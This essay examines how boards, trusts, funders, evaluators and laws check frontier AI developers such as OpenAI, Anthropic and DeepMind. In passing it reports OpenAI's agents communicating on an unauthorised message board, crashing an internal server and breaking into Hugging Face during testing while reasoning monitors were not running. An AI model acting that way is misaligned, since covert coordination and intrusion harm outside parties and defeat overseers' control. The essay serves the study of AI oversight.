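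According to the staff letter, the directors had told senior managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This could well be true for a nonprofit whose mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, since sometimes the company ought to close. Muehlhauser had said much the same about the Singularity Institute. But hundreds of people who had joined OpenAI partly for its mission signed the letter, which cited the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit for their jobs.

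The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the directors had removed him because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work or its finances. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to major stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

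Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that they had not known Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman disputed her account. She also said that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out.

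These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The directors may have concluded that they would never find out if a product was dangerous, even if they did not believe any particular one was. If Toner is right, they lacked the information to re-evaluate anything and removed Altman because they thought he was the reason. However, WilmerHale's full report is not public, so outsiders have to judge between the company's summary and the recollections of a director who lost her seat.

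The board therefore had legal power and some independence, but it had poor information and could not survive using its power. Some of this was its own fault. The directors needed secrecy to act, but because of it they had no lasting successor to the chief executive ready, no allies at Microsoft and no evidence prepared for the staff. A board that stopped a project because of an alarming test result could justify its decision more easily. But most safety test results are open to argument, and staff who own shares would still have a financial reason to object.

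The board's small size also mattered. Because it had only six directors, four people could dismiss Altman as chief executive, and a campaign aimed at those four could bring him back. A larger board might never have agreed to remove him, but if it had, his supporters would have had more trouble reversing the decision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change this plan. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

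The two states attached conditions in October 2025. In a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that only the nonprofit's board could appoint the company's directors, and that the board could also remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations.

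The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee holds most of the power over safety. It can require extra precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first chair under these rules would be Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

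This committee has an important source of outside support that Toner and her colleagues on the 2023 board did not have. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. Members of the nonprofit's board must also be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. A committee under pressure from investors could tell these officials, who have legal authority over charities, what was happening.

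The memorandum explicitly mentions the committee's power to halt a release, but not a power to halt training. This possible gap matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which may be broad enough to cover a training run, but the details are in a contract that OpenAI has not published.

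Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board members who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 would probably disagree, but he was reinstated five days later.

Some evidence against Weissman has since appeared. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. So the committee can at least slow a release. But without knowing which models it delayed, for how long or why, we can't tell whether it has ever asked OpenAI to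 make a major sacrifice.

There is less evidence that the committee played a part in the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to a cyber test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. When OpenAI announced its pauses in July and August, it didn't name the people who had ordered them.

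Either nobody told the committee about the warnings, or somebody did and the committee judged them no better than the staff had. The first explanation seems more likely, because the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain could find no staff whose job was to help them oversee the company. If nobody told the committee, its chair's right to information was too narrow. He receives what the company's directors receive, so a warning that stops with a team leader reaches neither him nor the directors.

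The committee also has trouble with independence. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such member by late October 2026, but had not named one when Not For Private Gain checked in September. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. This need not bias them, but it gives their companies an interest in getting OpenAI's products.

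OpenAI's two boards have almost the same members, which makes it hard for one to check the other. A director would have to approve a release in one meeting and then consider overruling it as a member of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI trains these directors each year on their separate duties, but experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that training is a weak remedy. Handing the decision to a different person worked better in those experiments.

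The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth almost $200 billion, which it plans to spend on good causes. Its directors must ignore the stake when making decisions about safety. But a long pause could cost the nonprofit billions of dollars it had meant to spend on curing diseases, and an altruistic director might find that harder to ignore than a loss to Microsoft.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

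Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so even a public-spirited board has reasons to put stockholders first. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock with no economic value and gave it to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. This stock lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

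The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan in which the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic thought that young companies work best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as a company affects more people. It also wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment.

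The board has since grown to seven seats. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But one of those appointees, Jay Kreps, left in May 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) used the company's certificate of incorporation to work out who held each seat in early October.

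| Who elects them | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacant seat |

The vacancy is serious because a board of six can split three to three, and the certificate lets the chief executive break a tie if he has no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors voted to halt a training run and the other three voted to continue, Amodei would have the deciding vote and could let the run go on. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not normally remove him either. The rules entitled the trust to a majority of the seats, but it had filled only three, and it could have fixed this at any time by appointing another director.

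The trust has the same problem with its own membership. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have elected their successors, which Anthropic says they do "in consultation with" the company. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two vacancies in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of America's central bank.

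These trustees are distinguished, but none is known for research on AI safety, whereas the first group included Paul Christiano, who is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks good at governance but is not really an AI safety body. The directors it has elected are mostly experienced business leaders. Narasimhan may be more useful here than his job title suggests, since drug companies regularly have to abandon expensive projects when a trial goes badly.

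Somebody on the trust or the board should know enough to disagree when Anthropic says that a test result is a false alarm, or be able to hire a person who does. A trustee can still be useful without being able to train a neural network. Stubbs, who has spent his career judging evidence, could ask good questions about a weak safety case.

The other vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares, though this doesn't mean that Cuéllar was biased. The trust could weaken this incentive by barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave.

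Reports differ on how much legal power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In the certificate, loops found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as giving a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust could then ask its directors to vote against them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, or replace those who refused.

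This route is slower than the one OpenAI's board took in 2023. Trustees who must first persuade or replace directors are less likely to act on a misunderstanding, and they would have time to prepare the staff. But an executive would probably see the attempt coming, and OpenAI's board kept its plan secret to prevent that.

The biggest doubt is whether the trust could survive a serious fight. From the start, Anthropic allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, because it thought it was unlikely to get such an unusual structure right on the first attempt. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the figures in its announcement.

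Under Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, its seven founders will together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder will have one vote on how to use it, but they cannot use it to elect the trust's directors. Employees will get a class of shares with votes on a limited set of questions. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

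If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to two of the groups most likely to resist a halt. In 2023, OpenAI's staff made their board back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and might also be able to vote. But people who chose to work at Anthropic may care more about safety than most investors do, and could vote to protect the trust from less careful managers.

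The founders' control protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want to sack Amodei for pausing, as he did in November. But the founders made the original decision to build powerful AI and have the most personal reasons to defend it. Their control also prevents shareholders from forcing the company to be careful, so the trust matters more after a share sale than before it.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a cautious board some legal and practical protection. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts the share price. An investor who bought shares after reading this would have a weaker complaint if the board later stopped a project.

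So far, the trust has visibly used its power only to choose directors. It may have settled disagreements with management quietly, or it may never have had a serious one. When OpenAI's crisis began, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. He may have meant that Anthropic's board would handle a crisis better. But if he meant that the board could never suddenly dismiss the chief executive, his answer should reassure investors more than everyone else, because such a board would be a weaker check on management.

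### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to create an independent body after selling their company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but neither company ever published a list of the board's members. The founders also negotiated for several years for a separate legal structure, and one idea was a form common among nonprofits. They argued that a single corporation should not control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks.

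Google had little reason to agree. It paid for DeepMind's research and had written off more than £1 billion of the company's debts in 2019. The founders could have resigned, but Google would still have owned the research. They would have had a much stronger position in 2014, when Google wanted to buy the company and they could still refuse to sell.

Google DeepMind has no board of its own with the legal power to overrule Google. Its researchers have ample expertise and information, and they can argue for stopping a project, but Google's managers and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, make the final decision. That board also oversees advertising, phones and self-driving cars.

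Being part of a large company may still make it easier to afford a halt. Google could stop training its best models for a year and remain profitable, because most of its income comes from elsewhere, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. An independent DeepMind would have needed billions of dollars from other investors, who might have put it under as much pressure as Google does. Formal independence would have helped only if somebody had funded DeepMind without asking for control.

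### An audit team that reports to the board

Most of these boards depend on managers to tell them what is going wrong. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that companies set up a team that checks their risk management and reports to the board. Banks and other large companies have used internal auditors for decades.

Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, which the auditors' professional body publishes. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its everyday risks, such as the engineers who train a model. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them, such as a safety team. The third is internal audit, whose staff don't build models or design safeguards, so they have no work of their own to defend when they check whether the other two lines are doing what the board thinks they are.

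Events at OpenAI over the summer show what such a team could add. The company had long stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems it used internally, but it later admitted that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor could have found this gap without predicting the attack on Hugging Face. They could have taken a list of current tests, checked which had a working monitor, and reported the gaps to the Safety and Security Committee. They could also have asked who decided on 27 June that stopping was not required, and what evidence that person had.

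How often auditors examine a system strongly affects their chance of catching a problem in time. About 60 days passed between the agents' first messages and the attack. If auditors had examined that system on one random day in each quarter, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of looking during those 60 days, compared with about one in six if they had visited once a year. A visit helps only if the auditors recognise what they see, which OpenAI's own staff did not at first.

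More frequent audits cost more and interrupt people's work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses this trade-off, how much technical information auditors should see, and whether they should be employees or outsiders. Employees are less likely to leak secrets, but their careers depend on the company. Outsiders are more independent, but a developer may hesitate to show them its most sensitive work. A company could use both, for example by having its own auditors do most of the checks and outsiders repeat a few.

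Schuett admits that internal audit has limits. It slows people down, senior managers can capture it, and it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The danger of capture is greatest if the chief executive hires the head of audit and sets the budget, so a board committee should do both. The committee should also meet the auditors without managers present. Such meetings would have been valuable to OpenAI's board, which learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

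Even a very good audit, like a safety case, could leave out Dai's larger question, because auditors usually check whether a company follows its rules. To cover it, the board would have to keep a record of the company's original reasons for building powerful AI and ask the auditors to report regularly on whether the assumptions behind them still hold. At OpenAI and Anthropic, one assumption would be that their systems are safer than those their rivals would build without them. The auditors couldn't settle whether this is true, but they could tell the board how much evidence the company has for it.

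## Checks by funders, evaluators and governments

Directors and internal auditors belong to the organisation they check. Outsiders have other kinds of power over it. A donor can stop giving, an evaluator can publish an embarrassing report, and a government can fine a company or take it to court. But outsiders can respond only to what they know, and they often learn it late.

### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

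GiveWell looked at the Singularity Institute because donors kept asking about it. In its *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He added in the comments that projects with some visible results in the short or medium term were easier to hold to account.

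When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff the following February, they told him they had no immediate plans for more money. He therefore wondered whether GiveWell should rate the institute a "hold", meaning existing donors should keep supporting it, or a "sell", meaning they should stop. This is a small example of re-evaluation, because it doesn't count a past donation as a reason to give again. He also wanted to see impressive achievements first, as he would again in 2012, and the staff thought this was a fair view for an outsider.

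Karnofsky could see only what the institute published and what its staff chose to tell him. By January 2012 its representatives had implied that they could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how. A charity can leave such questions unanswered if it has loyal donors.

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute was probably better for its mission than donating. He thought this would give the institute a reason to improve. He also feared that its work made a disaster more likely, because it encouraged people to build "agents", which act to achieve goals, when "tools" would be safer. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Dai had earlier raised a similar fear that the project might do more harm than good.

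He didn't take this to the extreme, because he thought the case for giving the institute some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. He suggested that donors who wanted to prevent human extinction could put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor picks a charity. This keeps their options open, because donors can't take back money they have already given to a charity.

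Karnofsky also said what might change his mind. He would carefully read up to 50,000 words of replies authorised by the institute's executive director or a majority of its board. He might also reconsider if the institute gained more impressive achievements or endorsements. He did not say how impressive they would have to be, but he gave the institute a clearer way to win him over than most rejected applicants get.

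Muehlhauser replied with a long list of reforms made since September 2011. The institute now had a donor database, monthly progress reports, and three or four people checking its bank accounts. A colleague argued that none of this would have happened if every donor had waited for improvements before giving. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of the reforms cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

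His colleague had a point, though, because the institute had needed money to hire people like Muehlhauser. A donor who withholds all funding may prevent the changes they want. The reforms all improved how the institute ran, and most came before the critique, so they are little evidence that pressure from donors can make an organisation reconsider its purpose.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

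Karnofsky later changed his mind, mostly for reasons he had not listed. He had assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry about the goals of a future AI, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no established field had relevant expertise, so there was nobody to defer to. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) also explained that he had become less insistent on feedback loops after reading about many philanthropists who seemed to have achieved a great deal mainly through careful reasoning.

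Karnofsky re-evaluated his position well. He had published his original reasons, so readers can see which ones he gave up, and he admitted that he might be wrong to give them up. But the change also made him easier to satisfy, because he would no longer be so pessimistic about a project without feedback loops, even though he still thought they were powerful and that many people undervalued them.

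By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 it reviewed MIRI far more thoroughly than most donors could. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt, divided four of them up to read in detail, and Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. One Open Philanthropy employee spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plan.

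The reviewers found most of the MIRI work they assessed technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year but recommended a grant of $500,000. It planned to reassess MIRI more deeply in two years, when it would probably want a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

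MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time to discuss the work enough. If that was right, their verdict was weak evidence against the research. An enthusiastic reviewer would be more informative, and Open Philanthropy soon found one.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support (2017)* recommended giving MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep this result confidential during the first round, so no outside reviewer had seen it then. This secrecy may have delayed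 better funding for MIRI by a year.

One enthusiastic reviewer is still weak evidence that the work is good. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of loving mediocre work. With nine reviewers, the chance that at least one loves it is 61%. Similarly, an unsafe design will eventually pass if its builders keep retesting it. Open Philanthropy was aware of the problem. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, and it claimed only that there was now better evidence that MIRI's research had a chance of being extremely valuable.

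Open Philanthropy set the amount of its next grant, $2.65 million in 2019, by combining the judgements of a committee. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced $7.7 million more, its largest grant so far. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, this would cover about 60% of MIRI's budget for two years. MIRI was keeping most of its research secret by then, and eight months later Soares wrote that the main programme had largely failed.

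A funder that pays for most of an organisation's work could insist on seeing that work and demand a formal review. Outsiders can't tell how much of MIRI's secret research Open Philanthropy saw, but funding probably helped MIRI to reconsider. The 2017 and 2019 grants were for general support, so they did not tie MIRI to one line of research. MIRI says the large donations of 2020 and 2021, along with its reduced research, let it go without a fundraiser while it re-evaluated its strategy. An organisation with only enough money for three months might have defended its old programme harder.

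Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined whether MIRI's research was good and whether it would be useful. The reservations Open Philanthropy published in 2016 also covered MIRI's undiplomatic style and its distance from universities, but not the danger of MIRI building an AI itself, which had been the first objection in Karnofsky's critique four years earlier.

### Writing reviews into a grant

In a grant proposal, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the Singularity Institute had helped to launch, set out plans to review its own work. Within six months, according to CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, it would be able to produce financial reports no more than a month out of date and would be using metrics for its mission to guide its programmes. It would also have systems for giving the board quarterly financial reports and the public a yearly review of its progress. Within a year,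 it would publish the metrics, its targets and an explicit account of how it expected to achieve its mission.

CFAR expected to meet about 80% of its milestones with the grant and about 15% without it, because it would otherwise spend its time selling workshops. These forecasts show a funder what the money is supposed to change and help it judge a bad result. If each of CFAR's six milestones had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of meeting two or fewer would be under 2%, so a result that poor would be a good reason to ask what had gone wrong.

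The milestones were mostly administrative. CFAR could have met every one and then found from its new metrics that its workshops helped nobody. CFAR also attached no consequence to missing them. A funder of an AI project could add a milestone that requires the developer to reconsider whether to continue, and make the next payment depend on the answer. The payments would have to be small and frequent enough for this to matter, since a developer that already has three years' money can ignore the rule for that long.

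### A grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from how OpenAI spent the money.

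Few funders can see as much of an organisation as Open Philanthropy could see of OpenAI. By early 2018, according to OpenAI, Karnofsky was one of its four directors, so he could vote as well as advise. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. In the deeper review, it would consider whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI to become one.

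The timing weakened this plan. In 2019, OpenAI set up its for-profit company and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The deeper review was due in 2020, by which time OpenAI could easily manage without another $10 million a year.

Open Philanthropy also had to judge people very close to its director, Karnofsky. Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, so readers could take it into account. But if the grant had turned out to be a mistake, Karnofsky would have had to tell his fiancée's brother that OpenAI was making the world more dangerous.

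Some critics thought OpenAI got more from the grant than Open Philanthropy did. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the benefit must have been endorsement as a safety-minded project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

One participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, had gone through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. They thought Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that nobody could clearly establish what difference he made. They also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner.

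Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of a breakthrough. On those invented figures, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. The grant would add much less if OpenAI could easily get the money elsewhere. So a funder who pays for a place on the board should count the faster progress as a harm, though perhaps a small one. If the harm was small, the money also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage.

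### What influence funders keep

Once a developer is funded by sales and investment, a donor has almost nothing to withhold. OpenAI's valuation in late 2023 was over 2,600 times the whole grant. Investors can still refuse to invest more, but most want a return, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman.

MIRI still needs donations. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million, about 56% of its goal, including a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other $1.8 million came from about 350 donors, who gave roughly $5,000 each on average. A donor giving $5,000 is unlikely to spend 100 hours studying MIRI's plans, so an organisation with many small donors may face less scrutiny than one with a single large funder, even though it needs the small donors' collective support.

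Donors who want to influence OpenAI or Anthropic can probably do more by funding the people who examine them. An evaluator with its own money can turn down a contract with bad terms.

### What outside evaluators could see before 2026

Evaluators usually know far more than donors about testing an AI, but they depend on the developer for access. Before autumn 2026, companies mostly brought them in to measure a model's abilities and find gaps in its safeguards. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

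The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and how well the model's safeguards worked. The British institute has expertise and official standing, and it can handle secret information that a company would not show to a charity. But no law requires a developer to submit a model, and the institute cannot forbid a release.

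Tests just before release also come late in Dai's sense. By then the company has trained the model and often used it internally, and customers may be waiting. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can argue for better safeguards or a delay, but the company decided to build the model months earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can examine training and internal use as well as the finished model, so they may notice problems while stopping is still fairly easy.

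Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It would therefore let independent evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. It wanted evaluators who had expertise in testing advanced models and owned no shares in the company. The scheme had begun by 15 October.

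According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic has no veto over their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

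Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and the lowest includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Evaluators in this tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

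| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
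| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for handling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It is unclear whether all the work had started by the beginning of December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what its staff plan to do, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo gave no start date.

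OpenAI's terms for its assessors are weaker than METR's at Anthropic. Altman had promised "employee-like access". But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

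OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to speak freely once OpenAI is part of the conversation. Access to internal messages might also have let an assessor question the advice staff gave in June not to stop the cyber test.

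Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe such limits essential. This right helps a good deal, because readers then at least know which claims to be suspicious of.

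Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He was least impressed by the agreement with Goodfire, which looked to him like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it is still an odd choice of evaluator because it might one day sell itself to OpenAI.

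Both developers choose who examines them, and Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, found that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Trade secrets are a real concern, since the details that reveal how dangerous a model is may also reveal how to build it. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

Short visits also miss problems. A six-week visit starting on a random day of the year would have had about a 28% chance of overlapping with the 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and a four-month visit about a 50% chance. Visitors who were there during those 60 days would also have needed to be looking at the right system.

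None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or a release. Evaluators can supply new information, which re-evaluation requires, but the company decides what to do about it. They also mostly ask whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. METR may be able to go further at Anthropic, because it can examine how the company manages risk. It could ask for the evidence behind Anthropic's claim that the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and publish an opinion on how good that evidence is.

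### What the law requires companies to review

Governments can compel companies to do things that evaluators have to negotiate for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must explain how the company considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

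The state also receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for them.

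Under SB 53, companies can still change their promises without much difficulty, though it is harder to do so secretly. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of its framework under this law, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026 by publishing the new version and its reasons. Anthropic did publish both on the day it dropped the pledge.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, the part that came closest to making a developer consider abandoning a finished model.

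Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it. The company's own annual reviews may miss this. However, an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find perfect compliance even when the framework is very weak.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, rights or society. One way for developers to show that they comply is to follow a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must assess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. They must record what changed in each new version and why. They must also normally update the risk reports on their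 most capable models at least every six months.

Under the code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must act before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

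The American laws are about how a company builds AI. The European code also requires a signatory to ask during development whether it should continue with a particular model, and it is the only one of these legal texts that makes "no" an explicit answer. This is closer to what Dai wanted, but each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to one model at a time. It never has to compare building powerful AI with not building it, or show that its original reasons for starting still hold, so it could approve every model without reconsidering the project as a whole.

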